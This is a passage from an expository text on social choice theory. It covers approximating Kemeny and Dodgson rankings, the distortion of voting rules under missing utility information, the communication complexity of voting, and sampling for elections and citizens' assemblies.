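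Much simpler methods have guarantees too. Phung and Hamel list a ratio of 4 for Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat, and a ratio of 5 for sorting options by the total share of votes against them in all pairwise contests. The second method gives the same order as the Borda count, so the Borda count never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. For the seven voters, it finds the optimum, with 8 points for A, 7 for B and 6 for C.

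### Approximating Dodgson and Young

Dodgson scores are harder to approximate. A greedy method repeatedly moves the option being scored up on one ballot, each time choosing the move that, per place moved, overtakes the most rivals the option still needs to beat. With m options, the resulting score is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m−1) times the true score. This factor is about 3.5 for twenty options and grows with the logarithm of m. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* proves, under a standard assumption about NP, that no fast method can reduce this factor by more than half. It also proves that approximating the Young score within any factor is NP-hard.

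A good approximation of Dodgson scores doesn't give a good approximation of the Dodgson ranking. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014), in *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, report that it is NP-hard even to tell a Dodgson winner from an option near the bottom of the ranking. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the options in the hard cases have very similar scores, meaning they are almost equally close to being Condorcet winners.

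Approximations seem to be far more accurate in typical elections than in the worst case. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) tests a rule that relaxes Dodgson's definition to make it easier to compute and rounds the resulting score. In 43 million randomly generated elections, it chose a different winner from Dodgson's rule only once. The simulations used several models of voter behavior, but real voters may not fit any of them.

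### Dividing goods among people

To choose an allocation of goods among a group, the aggregator needs to know people's utilities instead of their rankings. Maximizing the sum of utilities is trivial if each good's value to a person doesn't depend on what else she has, because each good goes to the person who values it most.

Dividing goods to maximize the sum of utilities becomes NP-hard when a good's value to a person depends on what else they get. Suppose Ruth and Tomas are dividing an electric mower and a hand mower. Ruth would get 10 units of utility from either, but nothing from a second mower. Tomas would get 9 units from the electric mower and nothing from the hand mower. The greedy method takes the goods one at a time and gives each to the person whose utility rises most. If the electric mower comes first, Ruth gets it, the hand mower is then useless to both, and the sum is 10. Giving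 the electric mower to Tomas and the hand mower to Ruth would produce 19.

Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved in 2001 that the greedy method always reaches at least half of the best sum if an extra good never becomes more valuable as a person acquires other goods. Vondrák raised the guarantee in 2008 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Khot and colleagues had already shown that a higher guarantee is NP-hard to achieve when the only available information is the utility of any package one asks about. (With thirty goods, each person has more than a billion packages to assess.)

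The best sum is much harder to approximate when some goods are worth more together, such as a left and a right shoe. Even if each person wants just one particular package, no fast method can guarantee a sum within a factor much smaller than the square root of the number of goods, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. With 100 goods, that factor is 10, so the guarantee is about a tenth of the best sum.

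The Nash product is hard to maximize even when the value of each good doesn't depend on which others a person gets. If Ruth values each of two goods at 10 and Tomas values each at 9, the sum is highest when Ruth gets both, but the product is then zero, compared with 90 if they get one each. If two people value every good identically, the most even split gives the highest product, and finding the most even split of a list of numbers is NP-hard.

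Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish showed in 2018 how to get within a factor of about 1.45 of the highest possible geometric mean of the utilities (for ten people, the tenth root of their product). Lee proved that fast methods can't get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P equals NP. A guarantee can look strong or weak depending on the scale used to express it. With ten people, a result within a factor of 1.45 on the geometric mean could have a product about 40 times smaller than the best one.

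### How fast exact solvers handle real elections

In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny* (2025), Phung and Hamel computed exact Kemeny rankings for elections from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, using a laptop and a limit of 300 seconds of solving time per election. More than 5,300 of the elections had at least twenty options and at least one majority cycle or tie to resolve, and all but four of these were solved within the limit. The largest had around a thousand options. In the slowest group, which averaged 356 options, the whole computation took about 3.5 seconds on average.

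The method first finds pairs whose order is certain, without going through the possible orders. If x beats y by a large enough margin, no arrangement of the options between them could make it worthwhile to put y first. This test typically settles more than 90 per cent of the pairs. The method then divides the options into blocks, where every option in an earlier block must come before every option in a later one, and solves each block separately with the 0-or-1 version of the program described above.

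These results depend on voters agreeing to some extent. Phung and Hamel also generated artificial elections with 100 options, and again only four exceeded the time limit. All four had five voters who put two neighbouring options in the right order barely more than half the time. The four real elections that exceeded the limit each had a block of more than 200 options that simple majorities couldn't divide.

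Most groups of people who want a Kemeny ranking can compute it exactly, even though the problem is NP-hard. Approximations matter more when there are many thousands of options, or when the answer is needed within a fraction of a second, as when a website merges the results of several search engines.

### Whether an approximate rule keeps the properties of the exact one

An approximate method is itself an aggregation rule, and it may lack the properties that made the original attractive. Young and Levenglick proved that only the Kemeny rule meets all their conditions, so any approximation that sometimes returns a different ranking must violate at least one of them.

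The best submitted ballot can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Suppose three voters rank four options A, M, B, C; B, M, C, A; and C, M, A, B. M beats each of the others by two votes to one, but no ballot has M at the top. The Borda count can fail in the same way, as it did in the eleven-voter example, where Paul won although Peter beat both rivals. Copeland's method always ranks a Condorcet winner first. So does the random pivot, because it places a Condorcet winner ahead of any other option chosen as the pivot. But in the seven-voter example, the random pivot ranks A, B and C first with a probability of one third each, although A wins under the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules and under the Borda count.

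A partial remedy is to divide the options into blocks, which is fast, and then approximate only within each block. A Condorcet winner always gets a block of its own at the front, so the aggregator will rank it first whichever approximation method she uses.

A ranking with a good approximation ratio can also put the wrong option first. Suppose 1,001 voters rank twenty options, and the Kemeny ranking has 76,000 disagreements, an average of 400 for each of the 190 pairs. A guarantee of 1 per cent then permits 760 additional disagreements. If the top option beats the second by 850 votes to 151, swapping them adds only 699. The guarantee would therefore allow a winner whom 85 per cent of voters consider worse than the runner-up. This may not matter for ordering search results, but it would matter a great deal in an election for a single office.

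Every approximation of Dodgson's rule with a finite ratio elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, because that candidate's score is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The exact rule, however, lacks two properties that most theorists consider basic. Moving the winner up on some ballots can make it lose (a failure of monotonicity), and so can replacing every ballot with two identical copies (a failure of homogeneity).

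Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues looked for approximations that would repair these defects. They found a monotonic rule whose scores are within a factor of 2 of Dodgson's, and proved that no monotonic rule can do better. This rule takes exponential time, but they also found a fast monotonic rule whose factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, which is essentially the best any fast method can achieve.

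Homogeneous rules can't approximate Dodgson's rule as closely. Their best possible ratio grows like m log m for m options, no matter how much computing time is available. A simple rule by Nicolaus Tideman achieves this ratio and is also monotonic. It adds up the margins of an option's pairwise defeats. For the seven voters, A's total is 1 and B and C each total 3, so A wins again. Tideman's rule therefore avoids both defects of Dodgson's rule, takes no longer to compute than a table of pairwise votes, and stays reasonably close to Dodgson's idea when there are only a few options.

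## How much is lost when people report only rankings?

An aggregator who wants the greatest social welfare can choose badly from rankings even with unlimited computing power, because rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between A and B. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Plurality picks A by 51 votes to 49. A's total welfare is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01, and B's is 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.99, so B would have produced about 2.8 times as much welfare.

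Picking B whenever the vote is close wouldn't solve the problem. The same ballots could come from 51 voters who care only about A and 49 who barely prefer B. Picking B would then be a slightly worse mistake, since A would be about 3.1 times as good.

### Defining the loss

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure this loss. The distortion of a rule is the largest value that the following ratio can take, over all profiles of rankings and all utilities that fit those rankings:

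welfare of the best option / welfare of the option the rule picks

A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option. If the distortion is 4, the chosen option may provide only a quarter of the possible welfare. Distortion is a worst-case bound like an approximation ratio, but it measures the loss caused by missing information instead of limited computing time.

The ratio is only useful with some restriction on the utilities. If one voter's utility for an option could be a million times everyone else's combined, the best option might be one that only this voter likes, and the ballots wouldn't show it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) points out that without any restriction, no deterministic rule (one that always picks the same option from the same ballots) has a finite distortion. Researchers therefore usually make the unit-sum assumption,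 which is that utilities are never negative and each person's utilities sum to 1, as they do in the example.

### Rules that pick a single option

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that plurality's distortion is at most m² with m options. At least 1/m of the voters rank the plurality winner first. Each of these voters values it at 1/m or more, because a person's favourite can't be worth less than the average option. With n voters, the winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², and no option's welfare can exceed n.

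With ten options, this guarantees only a hundredth of the possible welfare, but no deterministic rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Suppose 100 voters rank twelve options. Ten of the options each have ten voters who rank them first. Nobody ranks the other two, X and Y, first, but half the voters rank X second and the other half rank Y second. If the rule picks X or Y, the winner's welfare could be zero, because everyone might care only about their first choice. If it picks one of the ten favourites, the winner's welfare could be only 0.83, because its ten supporters might value all twelve options equally and nobody else might value it at all. Suppose these supporters all rank X second. The fifty voters who rank Y second might value their top two options at 0.5 each, and Y's welfare would then be 25.83, or 31 times as much.

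Many theorists prefer the Borda count and pairwise majority voting to plurality, but both have unbounded distortion. In the earlier example with the ballots A, M, B, C; B, M, C, A; and C, M, A, B, both rules pick M, which is worth nothing to anyone if each of the three voters cares only about their first choice.

### Lotteries

A randomized rule returns a lottery over the options, and we measure it by the average welfare it produces. In the vote between A and B, a coin toss gives every voter an expected utility of 0.5, for a total of 50. The better option has a total utility of at most 75.5, so the coin toss loses at most a factor of about 1.5.

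The loss from using a lottery grows with the number of options, though much more slowly than the loss from a deterministic rule. Suppose there are 100 options and 1,000 voters, and ten of the options are each the first choice of 100 voters. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten a probability of 10 per cent or less. That option's supporters might value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while every other voter values each of the 100 options at 0.01. The option's welfare would then be 109, but the lottery would produce at most 19 on average. In general, this kind of loss grows with the square root of the number of options.

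*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives the first rule that matches this rate. With 100 options, the rule draws a committee of ten options from a lottery designed so that, for every option, on average at most a tenth of the voters prefer that option to all ten members. Such a lottery always exists. The rule then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick at random from all 100 options or from the committee.

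This works because we can split the best option's welfare into two parts and bound the loss on each. The first part comes from voters who prefer the best option to every committee member. There are at most 100 of them on average, so they get at most 100 units from it, and a random option already produces 10 units. The second part comes from the other voters, who each like some committee member at least as much as the best option, and that member has a one in ten chance of being picked. Each part therefore shrinks by a factor of at most ten, and the coin toss at most doubles the loss, so the distortion is at most 20, or 2√m.

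### The best lottery for a given set of ballots

These bounds cover every possible set of ballots, but an aggregator has only one. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, gives a fast way to find the lottery with the smallest worst-case loss for that set.

Infinitely many utilities fit a given set of rankings, but the worst case always has a simple two-level form. Each voter values their top r options equally, at 1/r each, and the rest at zero, where r can differ between voters. The reason is that every unit-sum utility function that fits a ranking is a weighted average of these two-level functions. For example, the utilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 30 per cent of (1, 0, 0), plus 40 per cent of (1/2, 1/2, 0), plus 30 per cent of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A lottery's distortion is at most d if no option's welfare can exceed d times the lottery's. The difference between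 these two quantities is linear in each voter's utilities, so it is largest at one of the two-level functions. For every option a, the lottery must therefore satisfy

Σᵢ maxᵣ [(tᵢᵣ − d × Pᵢᵣ) / r] ≤ 0

Here tᵢᵣ is 1 if voter i ranks a among their top r options and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢᵣ is the probability that the lottery picks one of those r options. Both d and the probabilities are unknown, so their product isn't linear, but we can treat d times each option's probability as a single variable. The probabilities add up to 1, so these variables add up to d, and minimizing their sum is a linear program.

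For the seven voters from the previous section (three with A, B, C; two with B, C, A; two with C, A, B), the best lottery picks A with probability 40.1 per cent, B with 29.5 per cent and C with 30.4 per cent. Its distortion on these ballots is about 1.81. Always picking A, the Kemeny winner, has a distortion of 4. In the worst case for A, the first three voters are indifferent among all three options, the next two value B and C equally, and the last two want only C. A is then worth 1 in total and C 4.

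Ebadian and colleagues ran the program on 7,742 real elections from PrefLib. It took less than ten seconds on average and finished within a minute in 99 per cent of cases, though the five slowest took up to an hour and a half. They also calculated the best distortion that scoring rules can achieve when there are only a few options. These rules give points for each place in a ranking, then either pick the option with the most points or give each option a chance of winning proportional to its points.

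| Options | Most points wins | Chance proportional to points | Lower limit for any lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

### Voters and options as points in a space

Another way to restrict the utilities is to assume that voters and options are points in a space, such as a political spectrum. The distance between a voter and an option measures how much the voter dislikes it, and the aim is to minimize the total distance. The distances only have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the aggregator doesn't need to know where anyone is.

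Suppose A and B are one unit apart, and there are two voters, one who prefers A and one who prefers B. A deterministic rule has to pick one of them, say A. The voter who prefers A might be halfway between A and B, and the other voter might be at B. A's total distance is then 1.5 and B's is 0.5, so no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin gives an average total distance of 1, which is twice the optimum.

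Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a distortion of 3 is achievable with any number of options, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule that achieves it, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The option that loses the last point wins. In the example with seven voters, A starts with three points and B and C with two each. The voters who rank the options A, B, C remove both of C's points and one of B's. The B, C, A voters then remove two of A's points. Finally, the C, A, B voters remove B's last point and then A's, so A wins.

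Let w be the winner and o the best option. When a voter v removes a point from an option t, the winner still has a point, so v likes w at least as much as t. The point came from some voter u who ranks t first. By the triangle inequality,

d(v,w) ≤ d(v,t) ≤ d(v,o) + d(o,u) + d(u,t) ≤ d(v,o) + 2 × d(u,o)

The last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to o. Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so adding up all the inequalities shows that w's total distance is at most three times o's.

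The simplest lottery, which picks a random voter's first choice, also has a distortion of about 3. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) lowered the bound to 2.753. In 2026 Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) soon lowered the bound to 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proved the current best bound, 2.1248, with an argument whose main ideas came from the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can have a distortion below 2.1126.

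The rule extends a simple game in which one player draws two options from a lottery of her choice, her opponent names a third, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. Using the first player's best lottery to pick a single winner gives a distortion of 7/3, and a more flexible version of the game reduces this to 2.1248.

A lottery over many candidates is hard to audit and may sometimes elect someone most voters find unacceptable. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) showed that drawing the winner from a short list with equal chances can get the distortion below 3, and that the list's length doesn't depend on the size of the election. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) showed that two candidates are enough if their chances can be unequal. The improvement that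 holds for every election is too small to have any practical value, but if half the voters share a first choice, a lottery over two candidates guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3.

These numbers look much better than the unit-sum bounds, but they compare total distances instead of total utilities. They also depend on the strong assumption that two voters who are close together can't disagree much about how far away any option is.

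### Asking how strongly people feel

Asking each voter even one question about the strength of their preferences can remove most of the loss. In the vote between A and B, the aggregator could ask each voter how much they value A. Each voter's two utilities sum to 1, so she would also learn how much they value B, and she would pick B.

When there are many options, the aggregator can use the rankings to ask fewer questions. Suppose a voter has ranked 1,000 options and said how much the first one is worth to them. Their values never rise further down the list, so she can find where they drop below half of the top value by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain that point, which takes about ten questions. Finding where they drop below a quarter, an eighth and so on down to about a thousandth brings the total to around 100 questions. After doing this for every voter, she knows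 each value above about a thousandth of that voter's top value to within a factor of two, and the option with the highest estimated total has at least a third of the best possible welfare.

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) introduced this approach and proved that asking each voter a number of questions proportional to (log m)² is enough for constant distortion. Comparative questions, such as whether a voter likes their first choice at least twice as much as their fifth, work about as well and are probably easier to answer. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) proved that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of log m questions per voter for constant distortion. If such a method asks each voter only one question, its distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

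### When rankings are noisy

Rankings can also reveal strength without any extra questions if people sometimes rank options inconsistently. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that a voter ranks X above Z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(X) − u(Z))))

where utilities are between 0 and 1, and a higher β means that rankings follow utilities more closely. (Developers often assume the same formula when they train language models on human comparisons.) If β is 5, each of the 51 voters who slightly prefer A ranks it first with a probability of only 52 per cent, while the 49 who strongly prefer B almost always rank B first. B therefore wins by about 73 votes to 27.

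This reverses the earlier conclusion about voting rules. In large elections, the Borda count and Copeland's method both have a distortion of at most β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 5.1 when β is 5, however many options there are. Plurality's distortion is much higher and grows at least in proportion to the smaller of e^β and m.

But this only works if people with weak preferences waver. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea every time, and then her ballot doesn't show how weak her preference is. As β grows, the bound grows without limit.

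### Do worst cases and normalization decide the result?

Critics of distortion object that it judges a rule by profiles that may almost never occur. In the example with twelve options, ten voters have to be indifferent among all twelve. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) instead examines which rule does best on average when utilities are random. It studies a rule that scores each place in a ranking by the average value an option there would have if a separate coin toss set each option's value to 0 or 1. With three options the scores are 7/8, 4/8 and 1/8, which are equally spaced, so the rule always agrees with the Borda count, whose worst-case distortion is unbounded.

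But averages depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Caragiannis and Fehrs showed that if each value is almost always 0 and very rarely 1, every rule's average distortion is of order m, so no rule does much better than picking at random. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a random pick achieves at least half of the best welfare on average. A worst-case guarantee doesn't require choosing a distribution. Cai and colleagues defend such guarantees as a sign that a rule doesn't behave unreasonably, and note that the search for better bounds has led to new rules. Choosing the best lottery for the ballots actually cast also partly answers the objection to worst-case analysis, because the worst case is then taken only over the utilities that could lie behind those ballots.

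The objection to normalization is more serious. On the original scale, the workshop gave the three neighbours the most total welfare. But Ines's utilities sum to 20, while Ruth's and Tomas's sum to 12 each. If we rescale everyone's utilities to sum to 1, the playground scores 1.05, the garden 1.03 and the workshop 0.92. The show of hands chose the playground, so it loses nothing on this scale, compared with 4 units out of 17 before.

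The distortion depends on how utilities are normalized. Under the unit-range assumption, each person's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. With two options, a majority vote then always picks the best one, so its distortion falls from 3 to 1. The unit-sum assumption is sensitive to duplicates. If the neighbours added a second, identical workshop, Ines's rescaled value for a workshop would fall from 0.75 to 0.43, although she wants one as much as before. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that utilities are weighted sums of an option's features. The distortion of the best lottery then grows with the square root of the number of features, regardless of the number of options.

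One defence of normalization is that it gives every voter equal influence. This is a moral judgment, like "one person, one vote", rather than a measurement of how much people care. Some results also barely depend on normalization. The square-root bound for lotteries holds for both unit-sum and unit-range utilities. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* shows that if the aim is to maximize the Nash product, measured as a geometric mean, the best achievable distortion grows only with log m. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change this distortion, so no normalization is needed.

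The spatial model has the same problem, because it assumes that a unit of distance is equally bad for every voter. In *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) let voters weight distance differently and found that distortion is unbounded if the weights are unknown and unrestricted. If two voters are each exactly at their own favourite option, the better choice is the favourite of the voter who minds distance more, but the rankings don't show which voter that is.

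## How few people and how few questions are enough?

A ranking leaves out how strongly people feel, but it can contain far more information than the aggregator needs. Someone who ranks 20 restaurants has to think about all of them, although plurality voting uses only their first choice. The aggregator can save effort by asking each person less or by asking fewer people.

### How many bits each voting rule needs

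The communication complexity of an aggregation rule is the number of bits voters must send in the worst case under the most efficient way of questioning them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming one of 16 options takes four bits, because each answer can halve the list.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out this cost for most of the well-known rules. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, settled an important case that had remained open. The table shows how the cost per voter grows with the number of options, m. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers are only rough guides. (Bucklin's rule picks the option that needs the fewest places from the top of the ballots to reach a majority.)

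| Rule | Bits per voter | 16 options | 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | 4 | 10 |
| Instant-runoff | (log m)² | 16 | 100 |
| Bucklin | m | 16 | 1,024 |
| Borda, Copeland | m log m | 64 | 10,240 |

The Borda count is one of the quickest voting rules to compute, but it is among those that require the most communication, because in the worst case voters have to send their full rankings. De Panafieu and colleagues argue that the amount of communication matters more in practice than the amount of computation. Machines do the computing, but voters have to answer the questions, and they may give up or answer carelessly if there are too many.

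Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice. An aggregator can ask everyone for a favourite, then ask only the supporters of each eliminated option for their next choice among those remaining. When j options remain, the weakest has at most 1/j of the voters, since it can't have more than the average. With 20 options, voters name at most 1 + 1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/3 options each on average, or about 3.1. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that no other method can make the worst-case amount of questioning grow more slowly. But voters have to stay online or come back when prompted, which is more realistic for a club than for a national election.

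To prove that a voting rule needs a certain number of bits, researchers look for a large collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but where mixing any two, by taking some voters' ballots from one and the rest from the other, can produce a different winner. If the voters sent identical messages in two of these profiles, they would also send those messages in any mixture of the two. The aggregator would then announce the same winner for every mixture, which would sometimes be wrong. Each profile therefore needs its own sequence of messages, so a collection of a thousand profiles requires at least ten bits.

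### Packages of goods and issues

The number of questions needed rises much faster when people have preferences over packages of goods. Suppose Ruth and Tomas are dividing a ladder and a wheelbarrow. Ruth values the ladder at 6, the wheelbarrow at 3 and both together at 10. Tomas values the ladder at 7, the wheelbarrow at 4 and both together at 10. All four ways of dividing the goods then give a total of 10. If Ruth valued any one of her three packages slightly more, the only best division would be the one that gave her exactly that package. An aggregator who never asked her about one of the packages could therefore miss the best division.

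*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that this difficulty is general. Whatever values one person places on the packages, a second person could have values that make every division equally good. In the worst case, finding the best division therefore takes at least as much communication as listing all of one person's values, even if everyone is honest. With 30 goods, that list has more than a billion numbers.

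Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. With two people, giving all the goods to whoever values the whole lot most always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal showed that with 30 goods, guaranteeing any more than half takes at least 155 million bits of communication. A computer could send that many in seconds, but a person answering one yes-or-no question per second would need almost five years.

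The aggregator can do much better if she knows something about the preferences in advance. If a good never becomes more valuable to a person as they acquire others, the greedy method from the discussion of approximation guarantees at least half of the best total. It needs only one number per person for each good, or 60 numbers for two people and 30 goods. Nisan and Segal found that if the goods are identical, so that people care only about how many they get, the communication needed to get within a fixed percentage of the best total grows only with the logarithm of the number of goods.

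A town that votes on 30 yes-or-no issues also has more than a billion possible packages of decisions. The usual shortcut is to assume that preferences are separable, meaning that what a resident wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the town decides the others. Each resident then needs to give only 30 answers, or 30 numbers if the strength of their preferences also matters.

If preferences aren't separable, voting on each issue separately can produce a package that everyone ranks last. Suppose the three neighbours vote on a shed, a fence and a pond. Ruth wants the shed and the fence, Tomas wants the shed and the pond, and Ines wants the fence and the pond. They all think building everything would be the worst outcome, because they would have to borrow money. If each votes for the two projects in their favourite package, every project wins by two votes to one, and they build all three.

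A compromise is to let issues interact in pairs but not in larger groups. A resident's utility function then takes 465 numbers, 30 for the single issues and 435 for the pairs. That is still too many for most people to provide, but the aggregator could ask only about pairs that are likely to interact, such as two projects that need the same land.

### Asking the most useful question next

The results so far concern worst cases, and an aggregator can often stop much earlier if she chooses each question based on the previous answers. For each option, she works out the possible regret, which is the most welfare she could lose by choosing it, given what she knows. She then asks the question most likely to change or settle the choice, and stops when some option's possible regret is small enough.

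Suppose the aggregator is again choosing between the playground, the garden and the workshop, and wants the highest sum of utilities. It already knows that Ruth and Tomas each value the playground at 6, the garden at 5 and the workshop at 1. Ines has only ranked the workshop first, the garden second and the playground last, and her utilities could be anywhere between 0 and 20. Choosing the workshop could give a total up to 10 units below the best available, which would happen if Ines valued all three projects equally. The shortfall could be up to 12 for the garden and up to 18 for the playground.

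The aggregator now asks Ines whether the workshop is worth at least 10 units more to her than the garden. She values them at 15 and 4, so she says yes. The workshop's total must then be higher than the garden's and at least as high as the playground's. The possible regret of choosing it is zero, so the aggregator can stop without learning any of Ines's three numbers. If she were willing to risk losing 4 units, knowing that the gap was at least 6 would have been enough.

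*Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) reports that Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that finding an efficient sequence of questions is NP-hard for many common voting rules, but several later methods work well in practice. Another problem is that questions can reveal what other people have said. Ines might guess from the question about 10 units that her answer will decide the matter, and say yes even if the true gap is 3.

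### Asking a random sample

A city with a million residents can't question everyone at length, but it can question a random sample. Suppose each resident's utility for an option is between 0 and 1, and we want to estimate the average. Hoeffding's inequality says that if we draw k people at random, then

P(the sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2kε²)

We want an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, so we set ε to 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05:

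2 × e^(−2k × 0.0025) ≤ 0.05

k ≥ ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 737.8

So 738 people are enough, whether the population is a town, a country or the whole world, because the formula doesn't include population size. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many people. Adding options increases the number much less. To estimate 20 options at once with the same overall confidence, we replace ln(40) with ln(800), which gives 1,337 people. The option with the highest estimate is then less than 0.1 below the best one.

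Sampling can miss small groups. If one resident in 10,000 belongs to some group, a sample of 738 includes none of its members with probability 0.9999⁷³⁸, or about 93 per cent. This does little harm as long as everyone's utility is between 0 and 1, because such a group can change the average by at most 0.0001.

Missing a small group can do great harm when its members have far more at stake than everyone else. Suppose a dam would save 999,900 residents 15 euros each but destroy the other hundred's homes, worth 300,000 euros each. The city would lose about 15 million euros, or 15 euros per resident. A sample of about 740 residents that misses the hundred would show an average gain of 15 euros. If it included one of them, it would show an average loss of about 390 euros, far more than the true loss of 15.

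Hoeffding's inequality still applies if we allow for the wider range of possible values, but limiting the error to 15 euros would then require a sample of about 738 million people, far more than live in the city. Finding out who lives in the path of the dam and questioning them separately is much better, but that only works if the aggregator knows in advance which groups might have unusually large stakes.

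### Sampling voters to find the winner

The number of voters needed to identify the winner of an election from a sample depends mainly on how close the election is. If one of two candidates has 55 per cent support, a sample of 600 voters is enough to identify the winner with 95 per cent confidence. At 51 per cent it takes about 15,000 voters, and at 50.1 per cent about 1.5 million. If a single vote could change the result, every ballot has to be counted.

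Bhattacharyya and Dey extended this to other voting rules. They measure the margin of victory as the smallest share of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. For plurality, the required sample size depends on the margin and the desired confidence but not on the number of options. For the Borda count, it also grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Their guarantee for instant-runoff voting is much weaker, because the required sample grows with the cube of the number of options. They didn't prove that so many voters are necessary, but instant-runoff is sensitive to sampling error, because a small error in an early round can eliminate the option that would have won.

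### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who hear from experts, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. The sample is small, but each person can give the question much more thought than in a survey. Ireland held a citizens' assembly on abortion and then a referendum before legalizing it.

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) studied how well a random panel can stand in for a population in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*. They used the spatial model, where distance represents dislike, and had the panel pick the option with the smallest total distance from its members. The panel size needed to get close to the population's optimum on average grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, however large the population is.

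If a fixed rule picks a small panel, the total distance can be nearly five times the optimum. Picking the panel at random, with everyone equally likely to be selected, keeps the average total to at most three times the optimum, even with an unlimited number of options. But an unlucky draw can still produce a very bad panel. Caragiannis and colleagues show how to limit the damage from such draws with a selection method designed to give every sufficiently large group of similar people its share of seats.

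Real assemblies are often too small to measure public opinion precisely. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median assembly in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60 per cent of the population supports a policy, support among 40 random people will usually be between 45 and 75 per cent, and there is about a 7 per cent chance that most of them will oppose it.

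Members influence each other during discussion, so forty people who have spent several weekends together don't provide forty independent observations of what the public would think after the same process. A persuasive member or a poor facilitator can move the whole group. Spada and Peixoto suggest holding several independent assemblies on the same question, but note that this is expensive and technically difficult.

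### Who agrees to take part

The sampling guarantees also assume that everyone who is selected takes part. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to an assembly are willing to join. Organizers therefore invite thousands of people and draw the panel from the volunteers, using quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education to make the panel resemble the population.

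France's 2019 climate convention shows how much this process filters people. Recruiters contacted 96,500 telephone numbers, 4,100 people expressed interest, and 159 attended the first session. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) compared the members with the general public and found them broadly representative, though somewhat more favourable to climate policy from the start. The bias seems to have been modest, since the public ranked the climate measures in a similar order and a majority supported every convention proposal in the survey except a lower speed limit on motorways.

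An Austrian assembly on wealth inequality had a clearer bias. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer et al., 2025) compared the assembly's 50 members with volunteers who weren't selected and with a sample of the population. The panel was demographically representative, but it was drawn from volunteers who were more politically engaged and more supportive of redistribution than the public. Taking part improved members' knowledge and brought them closer together on specific tax proposals, but it didn't change their average support for redistribution, so the assembly's unusually high support came mainly from who had volunteered.

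A larger sample doesn't remove self-selection bias. Suppose half the population supports a policy, and supporters are twice as likely to volunteer as opponents. Two thirds of the volunteers will be supporters, whether there are forty of them or forty thousand. Quotas for age, gender and education won't help if support is equally common in every demographic group.

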